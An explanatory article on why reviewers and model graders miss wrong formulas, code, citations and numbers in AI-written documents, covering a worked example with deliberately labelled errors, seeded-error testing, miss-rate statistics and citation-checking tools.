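# Errors in formulas, code, citations and figures that reviewers of AI output miss

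## What embedded technical content is and why wrong content can look right

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write research reports, scientific papers, mathematical proofs and computer programs. Much of what a reader takes from such a document depends on its small technical parts. Embedded technical content means any formula, proof step, piece of code, citation, number, table or figure that sits inside a longer text and can be right or wrong regardless of the quality of the rest. For example, an otherwise excellent report may contain a mistaken calculation.

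Embedded technical content falls into four kinds, which can be wrong in different ways. A citation is wrong when the work does not exist or does not support the claim. A number, table or figure is wrong when it does not match the data or the calculation behind it. A formula or proof step is wrong when it does not follow from the definitions and steps before it. Code is wrong when it returns the wrong result for an input it should handle, and it may run for years without an error message.

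The overseer is the person or model that decides whether to accept, correct or reward an AI system's output. It can be a journal editor, a programmer who approves a change to a program, or a model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's output or judges whether it is correct. Developers often use model graders in place of human experts, including in training, where their scores make some kinds of output more likely and others less likely.

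A reviewer can err by passing a wrong item (a miss) or by flagging a correct one (a false alarm). A low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other, because a reviewer can avoid every miss by flagging everything, or every false alarm by approving everything.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has written the following passage in a company report. The company, the data and the reference are all invented.

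> We tried a new sign-up form on 200 visitors and kept the old form for another 200. With the new form 142 visitors (62%) finished signing up, against 110 (55%) with the old one. The pooled rate is 0.585, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.585 × 0.415 / 400) = 0.0246. This gives z = 2.84, a significant improvement. Halvorsen and Pike (2019), in "Form length and completion in online registration", found a similar gain. We took median completion times from the function below.

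```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The passage contains four mistakes, and the formula does the most damage. A standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move a result, and z is the observed gap divided by that standard error. By convention a z above 1.96 counts as significant. The product 0.585 × 0.415 is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. Dividing it by 400 gives the variance of one rate measured on all 400 visitors. But the report compares two rates, each measured on 200 visitors, and chance moves both of them. Their variances add:

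0.585 × 0.415 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.00243

The square root is 0.0493, exactly twice the printed value, so z falls to 0.07 / 0.0493 = 1.42. If the forms worked equally well, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time, whereas the printed z implies less than 0.5%. The result therefore doesn't support the claim of a "significant improvement". With rates like these, a seven-point gap would need about 380 visitors in each group for z to reach 1.96.

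A reviewer who rechecked the printed arithmetic would not have caught this, because the square root of 0.585 × 0.415 / 400 is 0.0246. Working out the standard error from the two groups, without copying the report's formula, would expose the mistake.

The count of 142 and the rate of 62% cannot both be right, because 62% of 200 is 124. The pooled rate shows that the count is wrong and that someone has swapped two of its digits, since 0.585 × 400 is 234, and subtracting the 110 sign-ups on the old form leaves 124.

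Calculation can't show that the Halvorsen and Pike citation is wrong. The names, year and title are all plausible, and a reviewer has to search for the paper to find that it doesn't exist. The median function returns the middle item of a sorted list, which is correct for 3, 5 and 9. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, however, it returns 3, when the median is 2.5. Only a list of even length can expose the fault, so whether a reviewer finds it by running the code depends on the choice of test inputs.

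### Reading, recomputing and looking up

Surface form is the layout, notation, fluency and tone that a reader sees without recomputing, running or looking anything up. With the correct factor in the formula, the passage would still have its square root sign, four decimal places and an equally confident conclusion, even though that conclusion would change from "significant" to "not significant". A reviewer who judges by surface form therefore has no reason to score the two versions differently.

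When a person writes technical content, how well it reads can be a fair clue to whether it is correct, because someone who gets the formula wrong may well fumble the explanation too. Language models can produce a polished explanation whether or not the formula is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an essay on handing safety research to AI systems, raises a related worry that AI agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers struggle to spot even when the repair would be easy. The essay argues this point without measuring it, but the argument is a reason not to rely on habits learned from checking people's work.

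Reading takes time in proportion to length and mainly exposes inconsistencies visible in the text. Recomputing means producing the item again from its inputs by arithmetic, derivation or running a program. It may take only a minute, but the reviewer needs the inputs and the right method. Someone who does not know how variances combine could study the formula for hours and still miss an error. Looking up requires access to something outside the document. Checking that a paper exists takes little skill, but judging whether it supports a claim may require reading it closely.

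Reviewers who look something up also have to check the specific item in doubt. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, a study of people overseeing an AI system, participants researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Expert reviewers do not always get as far as the technical content. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and AI peer reviews, only 42.7% of the human reviews engaged in substance with equations or formal results. (The models ranged from 28.6% to 75.8%, though engaging with an equation is not the same as checking it.)

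A recent experiment tested a case similar to the worked example. Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, had 687 academics and 113 psychology students rate the quality of a research abstract. For 393 of them, the abstract contained a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) of p < .001, when the test statistic printed beside it gave p = .01. The error made no difference to the ratings. When the researchers asked which three aspects had mattered most to each rating, only three responses identified the error. Yet participants rated the importance of error-free statistical reporting at 6.07 out of 7 on average.

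Nobody had told these participants to look for errors, so the result describes what people notice in ordinary reading, not a miss rate. Recomputing also shows that p = .01, the value in the version meant to be error-free, is correct only for a one-sided test, which counts extreme results in one direction. The more usual two-sided test gives .02.

### Eriksson's nonsense equation

Technical content might raise a text's rating even when it is meaningless. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this directly. Kimmo Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that researchers there were too much in awe of equations.

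Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, which was a master's for 88% of them and a doctorate for the rest. Each participant read two abstracts from published papers, one on food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the equation's symbols could stand for.

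Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. The measure was each participant's rating of the abstract with the equation minus their rating of the abstract without it.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
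| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The rise was statistically significant overall, for humanities and social science, and for the "other" group. The figures for medicine and for mathematics, science and technology were not significant. Experience did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

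The result for medicine is uncertain because it rests on 16 people. The published spread of their ratings puts the true effect anywhere from about −5 to +11, a range that includes both zero and the result for the humanities. Eriksson found no effect among medical graduates, but could not have ruled one out. Press coverage reported a positive finding instead. Mother Jones' *How Technical Sounding Nonsense Can Boost Your Career Prospects* (2012) listed medicine among the fields where the equation raised ratings, and Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) did the same, adding the word "disturbingly". This is a real citation error of the kind in the worked example. Both sentences read well, and only checking the original paper shows that they are wrong.

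The study randomly assigned which abstract got the extra sentence, so it is good evidence that the sentence caused the higher ratings, but much weaker evidence of why. No group saw an extra sentence without an equation, so some of the rise may have come from the mere mention of a model, which suggests that the researchers did more work. Degrees were not randomly assigned, and Eriksson acknowledged that something other than mathematical training might explain the differences between fields. The participants were online workers, paid fifty cents for about five minutes, who judged overall quality and not correctness. The average effect of adding the sentence, which contained a single equation, was under a quarter of a standard deviation. It would be a mistake to assume the same 4.7-point rise for a professional reviewer with a full manuscript.

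Nobody seems to have published a direct replication since. The most similar studies are about neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues found in 2008 that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists, much like the split between fields in the equation study. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) found the same effect in experiments with 385 college students.

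Another related finding deserves little weight. In a 2014 study by Tal and Wansink, 57 people read about a drug, and half of them also saw the chemical formula of its active ingredient. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, against 3.8 for the others. The same study found a similar effect for simple charts. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat the study, by Dragicevic and Jansen. According to Aviz's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, their four experiments suggested another explanation, that charts help people understand the data. Journals have also retracted several of Wansink's other papers, as Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some* recounted.

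Equations may put readers off as well as impress them, and neither reaction involves checking the equations. Scientific American's *Scientists They're Just Like Us! They Don't Like Equations Either* described a study in which papers with a lot of mathematical detail drew fewer citations from other researchers.

### Citations and notation as signals of quality

The evidence on citations is larger and more recent. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which a representative sample of 4,927 American adults read AI-generated search answers. Adding reference links raised trust in the answers as much when the links were broken, invalid or made up as when they were valid.

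*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a partial exception. Citations raised trust among its 303 participants too, but random citations raised it less than relevant ones. The random links came from other people's questions, so the web address could show that something was wrong, whereas a made-up reference may look on topic. Participants rarely looked. Of the 197 who saw citations, 83 moved the mouse over one at least once, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations.

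Two public platforms on which users vote between pairs of AI answers give contrasting results. On *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Users of *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons by 102 researchers with access to the cited sources, and found that they slightly favoured answers with fewer citations. Expertise and access to sources probably both help people judge citations, but the platforms differ in their users and their questions, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

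A model grader without access to the sources can judge a citation only by its surface form. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four language models without access to the sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the spread of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points when the researchers judged and by 5.2 to 7.5 points when the models did.

Mathematical notation can have a similar effect. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated graders on university-level proofs, two models, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave somewhat higher scores to proofs dense in symbols and equations. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so notation density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either model's scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no significant correlation in the same test, so not all graders share this bias.

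## Measuring how often reviewers miss errors

Ratings and preferences show what impresses a reader, not how often the reader misses errors. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing both how many errors a reviewer found and how many there were. In ordinary work nobody knows the total, since an editor hears only about the errors that reviewers report. In a seeded-error test, a tester plants a known number of errors, records where they are and counts how many the reviewer finds.

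### Running a seeded-error test

Suppose a company wants to know how well one reviewer checks reports written by an AI system. The tester has 100 reports to work with and takes these steps:

1. Choose the error types. They should be errors that the AI system really makes and that would do harm if they got through. Planting wrong citations reveals nothing about how well the reviewer checks formulas, so each type needs its own errors. Difficulty should vary too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, grades its planted errors from subtle to blatant.

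2. Plant the errors and record them. The tester changes one item in each of 40 reports and notes its place, the old and new wording, and why the new wording is wrong. A second expert should confirm that each change really is an error. For *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a junior radiologist inserted errors into 100 reports and senior colleagues decided together which to keep, leaving 397. With a full record, the tester can also take every planted error out again before anyone uses the reports.

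3. Include clean documents. The other 60 reports stay as they are, and any flag on them counts as a false alarm. This works only if they really are clean. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, had three readers independently search their test reports for errors that nobody had planted.

4. Keep the reviewer unaware of which reports contain planted errors. The tester shuffles all 100 and makes sure that fonts, file dates and edit histories give nothing away.

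5. Score the answers by a rule fixed in advance. A comment that the statistics need work should not count as finding a wrong standard error. If the reviewer flags a real error that nobody planted, the scorer should not count it as a false alarm.

6. Compute an interval for each rate, because a different set of errors would have given a somewhat different result.

In this example the reviewer finds 28 of the 40 planted errors and flags 6 of the 60 clean reports. The miss rate is 12/40, or 30%, and the false alarm rate is 6/60, or 10%. A common choice of interval for a proportion, which Shen and colleagues also used, is the Wilson interval:

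(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 40, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. By the same formula, the false alarm rate is between 5% and 20%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. Even a reviewer who found all 40 errors could have a true miss rate of up to 9%.

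The Wilson formula treats the 40 errors as independent, which is reasonable if each report contains one error. If four reports contain ten errors each, a difficult topic or a tired reviewer could affect ten results at once, and the true uncertainty would be larger. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* accounts for this by resampling whole papers. It draws a random set of papers 2,000 times, allowing repeats within each set, and recalculates the detection rate each time to see how much it varies.

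### How many errors remain after review

Anyone relying on reviewed work needs to know how much of what the reviewer passed is still wrong. That depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewer. With base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f, the share of passed items that are wrong is:

b m / (b m + (1 − b)(1 − f))

Suppose the AI system gets 20% of its reports wrong in normal use. Of 1,000 reports, 200 are wrong and the reviewer passes 60 of them. The other 800 are right and the reviewer passes 720. So 60 of the 780 passed reports, or 7.7%, are wrong. The two ends of the interval for the miss rate give about 5% and 11%.

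In the seeded-error test, 12 of the 66 passed reports (18%) were wrong. This share is higher than in normal work only because the tester put errors in 40% of the reports. Miss rates can carry over from a test to normal work, but the share of passed items that are wrong can't, unless errors are equally common in both.

The next table shows how much the base rate matters, with the false alarm rate fixed at 10%.

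| Base rate | Still wrong at a 10% miss rate | At a 30% miss rate | At a 70% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 43.8% |

A careless reviewer of a reliable system can therefore leave a smaller share of errors than a careful reviewer of an unreliable one. The share also depends on false alarms. A reviewer who flags 30% of reports at random catches 30% of the errors, which means a miss rate of 70%, but also has a false alarm rate of 30%. The formula then gives 20%, the same as the base rate, so the review does not reduce the share of errors.

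The base rate is usually the hardest of the three numbers to get. The most direct way to measure it is to check a random sample of the system's output thoroughly, recomputing and looking up everything. It can also be estimated from the share of normal reports that the reviewer flags. If that share is q, the base rate is (q − f)/(1 − m − f). For example, if a reviewer with the rates above flags 22% of normal reports, the estimated base rate is 0.12/0.6, or 20%. But this estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. It would be 26% if the true false alarm rate were 5%, and 4% if it were 20%. Both false alarm rates lie within the interval from the test.

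### What human reviewers find

The BMJ, a British medical journal, has tested its own reviewers with planted errors more than once. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports how 607 of them did on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70%. They did worse on the minor errors, finding about one of the five, according to figures in *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on academic publishing.

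The data came from a trial of reviewer training that the same team had published four years earlier, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The team took three published reports of randomised trials about organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and introduced the errors. Two researchers separately counted the major errors each review mentioned, without knowing who the reviewer was or which group they were in. Their counts agreed closely.

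Reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning participants to groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Most reviewers recommended rejecting the papers, including 76% of untrained reviewers for the second paper, so they often reached the right verdict after finding two or three of the nine errors. That may be enough for a journal deciding whether to publish, but not for someone who means to correct an AI-written report and then use it, because every error the reviewer doesn't mention stays in.

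Only 48% of eligible reviewers volunteered, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). The BMJ's reviewers as a whole may therefore miss more than the averages suggest. The trial did not measure false alarms, so using its miss rates in the formula above requires a guess at f. Other trials also suggest high miss rates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by groups of AI agents, reports that human reviewers find between a quarter and a third of planted errors or weaknesses.

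Training helped reviewers find slightly more major errors for a while. One group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a control group had neither. On the next paper, the self-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. Both trained groups' leads over the control group were statistically significant. About six months after the training, the averages were 3.37 for self-study, 3.18 for the workshop and 2.71 for the control group, and the differences were no longer significant after adjustment. Houghton's commentary summarises this work as finding no significant improvement, which leaves out the early gain.

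Later reviews are no more encouraging about training. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, looked at ten studies and concluded that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found that training did not improve the quality of reviews, but adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations. That result rests on two trials at one Spanish journal, and the rating scale measured how well authors reported their research, not whether it was correct. Still, it suggests that adding a reviewer with the missing skill may work better than giving the existing reviewers a short course.

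Reviewers may also overestimate what training did for them. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), Wong, Strowd and colleagues gave neurology residents (doctors in specialist training) five manuscripts with ten planted errors each. Half the residents had a mentor to discuss their reviews with. The mentored residents reported a better understanding of research methods than the others, but their test scores and the quality of their reviews were not significantly better.

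Recent tests have used documents that doctors handle every day, some of them written by AI, rather than journal papers. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to adequately fix each of the four errors. The miss rate was therefore 65% to 75%, close to the BMJ's, although with only 20 physicians each of these rates is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an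 error, yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

Radiologists checking reports did much better. Shen and colleagues gave 12 radiologists 100 emergency reports, half of which contained planted errors such as a missing finding or "left" in place of "right". Residents found about half of the 64 errors, and more experienced radiologists found between 69% and 94%. In an earlier study by Gertz and colleagues, senior radiologists found 89.3% of planted errors and less experienced ones 80.0%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article.

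These studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap with certainty. One likely reason is that many of the radiology errors were contradictions between two parts of a report, which a careful reader can spot without outside knowledge. The radiologists also knew that their only task was to find errors, whereas peer reviewers and physicians answering messages have other things to do at the same time. A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of reviewer, document, error type and task, so a company can't use the radiologists' figure as the miss rate for its own financial reports.

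### Planted errors and natural errors

A test with planted errors predicts performance on real ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. The best check is to use a document whose errors nobody planted. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues did this in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), using a published study of stem cell treatment for heart failure. The study contained at least 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that could not both be true. For example, it reported 18.1% of a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for 0.5%. It also reported a fall from 1546 to 1539 as a change of −29.3.

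The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. The participants missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the participants found none. Those who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task did only somewhat better, finding 11.5%.

This miss rate is far higher than the BMJ's, but it does not prove that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. Half of the participants were medical students, the typical reader spent 20 minutes, and all 39 discrepancies came from one paper that had already passed peer review. Errors that peer reviewers miss are probably harder to spot than average. For the same reason, anyone checking a document that others have already approved can expect a higher miss rate than a test on unreviewed errors would suggest.

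Planted errors can also differ in kind from the errors that papers usually contain. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a hand audit of five finished research papers, most of them written by AI. The numbers were almost always right. The remaining errors were sentences that claimed more than the study had tested, one or two per paper. Planting wrong numbers in papers like these would test a skill that reviewers rarely need, and would not show how often they miss overstated claims.

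Testers may also plant too few omissions, because altering a number is easier than removing a necessary caveat without leaving a trace. Yet *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The results of Shen and colleagues' test fit this pattern, with one group of residents finding 25% of the critical omissions and the other 50%.

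One alternative is to collect real errors from correction records. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from 4,480 reports whose modification history showed mistakes made in practice. These errors are realistic, but someone had already caught every one of them, so a test built this way leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. Using planted and recorded errors together covers a wider range of errors than using either alone.

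Readers sometimes can't tell genuine errors from planted ones. Times Higher Education's *Mistakes found in paper that identified retraction-error link* (2015) reports that an academic found three mistakes in a paper by Cole's group about errors in retracted research, and wondered whether someone had inserted them to test readers' alertness. The mistakes were genuine.

### Reviewers who expect a test

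Reviewers may look harder for errors when they know they are being tested. The BMJ reviewers in the training trial knew that the papers were part of a study. Some searched for the papers online and found that they came from published articles. A few then assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and searched more carefully. Schroter and colleagues also pointed out that unpaid reviewers might put less effort into an artificial task. Some of these effects would increase the number of errors found and others would reduce it, and the trial could not measure the net effect.

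In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn reported an earlier, roughly comparable trial at the BMJ, in which they sent reviewers one paper with eight planted errors. Bruce and colleagues note that one of the five groups received the paper in the usual way and did not know about the study. Reviewers mentioned two of the eight errors on average, and the groups did not differ significantly. But the reported averages combined the unaware group with the most similar informed group, so a modest effect of knowing about the study could have been missed.

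Knowing about a study is also different from being told to find errors, and even people who are told to may not look. Cole and colleagues told every participant to look for discrepancies, but only 30% later described looking for them in both of the paper's first two tables. Many had been comparing the groups of patients or thinking about the conclusions.

Reviewers who do look for errors may stop before listing them all. A reviewer in one of the BMJ's tests later explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that the paper had been unpublishable, so the review listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list on request. If a test counts only the errors mentioned, this reviewer would be counted as having missed most of them. A tester can avoid the problem by asking for every error, or by planting only one or two in each document so that it can still be fixed.

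The share of faulty documents can also influence reviewers. Shen and colleagues chose to have errors in half of their test reports so that a small test would give precise results. A reviewer who has just found mistakes in several reports has good reason to suspect the next one, but may read faster in normal work after fifty clean reports in a row. The safest design is to tell everyone at the start that their work will occasionally include planted errors, then slip a few into the ordinary workload over several months. This is slow, because including 40 planted errors at a realistic rate may take hundreds of documents.

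### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers who check the same document separately can provide an estimate of its errors without anyone planting any. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12 errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors in the document, those 10 are half of 20. The general formula is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

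12 × 10 / 6 = 20

One reviewer found 12 errors and the other found 10, including 6 that both found, so together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which means both reviewers missed about 4. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

The estimate is rough with such small numbers. If the lists had shared 5 errors, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 unseen. If they had shared 7, it would be about 17, with 2 unseen. Someone also has to remove false alarms first, since a false alarm on only one list inflates the estimated total.

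A more serious problem is that reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If the document also contains 10 errors in a statistical appendix that neither reviewer can follow, their lists don't change. The estimate is still 20 errors in total and 4 unseen, but the document actually has 30, and 14 are unseen. The method can count only errors that each reviewer had some chance of finding. Whenever the same errors are hard for both reviewers to find, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

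Cole and colleagues' data show how strong this effect can be. Readers found an average of 4.7% of the discrepancies. If all discrepancies had been equally easy to find and all readers equally able, the chance that all 260 readers would miss any given discrepancy would have been about 1 in 250,000. Yet none noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart failure class of −24.8, on a scale with no negative values. By contrast, 18% noticed the most visible discrepancy.

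Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than it would if their errors were independent, and this applies to AI reviewers too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Different systems can still complement one another. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, and comparing the systems' lists would not have revealed them if they had not been planted. When estimating missed errors from the overlap between two reviewers' lists, it is better to choose reviewers with different training.

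### What a spot check catches

When a full check would take too long, people often check a few items at random. Suppose a report has 40 references and 3 of them are bad. A reviewer who looks up 5 will miss all three if they happen to be among the 35 left unchecked. The chance of that is:

(35 × 34 × 33) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 66%

If three of the 40 references in a list are wrong, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss all three about 66% of the time. A reviewer who checks 15 will still miss all three 23% of the time. To bring the chance below 5%, the reviewer has to check 25.

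Even then, the reviewer has probably not found every bad reference. Checking 25 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of the three, but only a 23% chance of catching all of them. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad reference they look up. If the reviewer misses 30% of those, checking 25 references will find none of the three 17% of the time.

Spot checks are much better at detecting widespread problems than isolated ones. If 20 of the 40 references were bad, checking 5 would miss them all only 2% of the time. A clean result from 5 references is therefore good evidence that the list is not mostly invented, but poor evidence that it is free of errors. If a check finds a bad reference, it makes sense to check the rest instead of correcting only that one.

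The number of items the reviewer checks matters more than the fraction of the total they make up. In a collection of 400 references with 30 bad ones, the same proportion as before, checking 37, less than a tenth of the collection, is enough to bring the chance of missing all the bad ones below 5%. Random checks are therefore more efficient for judging a source that produces a lot of work, such as a laboratory or an AI system, than for certifying a single document.

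### The cost of random audits

In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) used a computer simulation to estimate how much auditing science would need. Their model has 100 laboratories, each with a level of effort from 1 to 100. Laboratories with lower effort can test more hypotheses but produce more false positives (wrong hypotheses that appear to be right). Those that publish the most positive results are the most likely to have "child" laboratories, which inherit their level of effort, so over time the model favours low-effort laboratories. The chance of declaring a false hypothesis true starts at 5% and, in nearly every simulation without audits, climbs to its maximum of 67%.

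In the model, auditors periodically examine the record of a random laboratory with at least 50 papers and close it if its false positive rate is in the worst third. The audited laboratory, its parent and its children also raise their effort. Auditing 1.35% of all papers prevented the collapse in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%. Judging laboratories on as few as 25 papers worked less well because chance had more influence on which ones looked bad.

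Barnett and colleagues estimated that auditing 1.94% of papers would cost $169 for every paper published. For research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, that meant $15.9 million a year to audit 1,824 of 94,000 papers. This total does not follow from the study's stated assumptions of one auditor for every ten papers, employed for one month on a salary of $105,000 a year. A month's salary is $8,750, so an audit should cost $875 per paper, or $1.6 million in all. The published total is ten times larger and matches a month of work on each paper. Either the stated workload or the cost is wrong by a factor of ten, unless the calculation included something the study doesn't describe.

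The audits worked mainly by leading laboratories to raise their effort. When laboratories did not do so after an audit, only 0.4% of simulations avoided the collapse, about the same as with no audits. Closing the worst laboratories was unnecessary. With no closures, 90% of simulations avoided the collapse, compared with 71% under the standard rule. An AI system does not become more careful because someone might audit it, so the same benefit would require developers to act on what the audits find.

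The model also assumes that auditors can see exactly how many of a laboratory's findings are false. Random errors of about 20% in that judgement made no difference, but the simulation did not include auditors who consistently overlook the same kind of error, as real reviewers do. Audits at the 1.35% level failed in every simulation that began with low or middling effort. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that research may currently be in that state, in which case real audits might have to be far more frequent and expensive.

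## Checking citations

A citation can fail in four ways, and a reviewer can check for them in this order:

1. The cited work may not exist.
2. The work may exist, but with other authors, another title or another identifier.
3. The work may not support the claim.
4. The journal may have retracted the work.

The order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. If the identifier is wrong, for example, the reviewer will search for retractions of the wrong paper. Software can do much of the first, second and fourth checks. The third usually needs someone to read the source, and citations fail it far more often than they refer to invented works.

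### Finding the work

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes an automatic checker in enough detail to follow. The program takes these steps for each reference:

1. Look up the DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper, and compare the registered title with the cited one.
2. Do the same with any identifier from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review.
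3. If neither confirms the reference, search Crossref and OpenAlex, two large databases of publication records.
4. Score the similarity of the titles. At 85% or more the reference counts as verified, from 50% to 85% as a partial match, and below 50% as not found.
5. Search again for the doubtful references, and compare the authors' surnames as well.

A person then judges the references the program could not settle. İlter ran the check on 9,281 references from 50 survey papers about language models. The program verified 93.1% of them in the first four steps, and a person judged 326. Most of the 326 were real papers, or blog posts, theses and technical reports that the databases cover poorly, and only 13 were made up.

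A web search can find some of the works that databases lack. Russinovich's *RefChecker* describes an open-source tool that first checks Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref, then has a language model search the web for references that are probably invented. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that one scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper.

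Web searches can also seem to confirm works that don't exist. When a published paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar may create an entry for it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of these entries. Their own checker accepts a title if several papers cite it, so it would pass an invention that many authors had copied. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes another checking tool, mentions one invented reference that appeared in 16 separate papers. A reviewer should therefore look for the work itself, or at least its abstract, rather than rely on a list of papers that cite it.

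### Matching the details

Many invented references borrow parts of real ones. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. By this count, 66 had nothing in common with any real work, 27 mixed real and false details, and 4 had an identifier that led to a different paper. (Ansari was the only coder, so the boundaries between these groups are uncertain.)

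One of the 100 citations credited a real paper about web agents to "John Doe and Jane Smith". Anyone who read the reference list could have spotted that. Another citation left out two of a paper's real authors, added someone else and named the wrong conference. A reviewer could find those errors only by checking the citation against the paper.

Authors' names are often the best clue. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker flagged 94 of the same 100 references, mostly because the authors didn't match. The test included no genuine references, so it didn't measure false alarms.

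Comparing authors worked much less well in İlter's audit. Nine of the 13 invented references combined parts of real works, and the comparison flagged only two of those nine. Five had titles so altered that the search did not find the real work, so there were no authors to compare. Two of the nine gave the correct arXiv number of the paper they misdescribed. One cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, but gave an invented author list and added "with GPT-4" to the title. The link works and leads to a real paper, so a reviewer has to compare the title, authors and venue on that page with the reference.

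A mismatch between a sentence and the paper it cites isn't always the author's fault. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper on moth pheromones that thousands of unrelated studies cited because of an error in the DOI system. One study cited it in a sentence about organic materials in electronic devices.

### Reading the source

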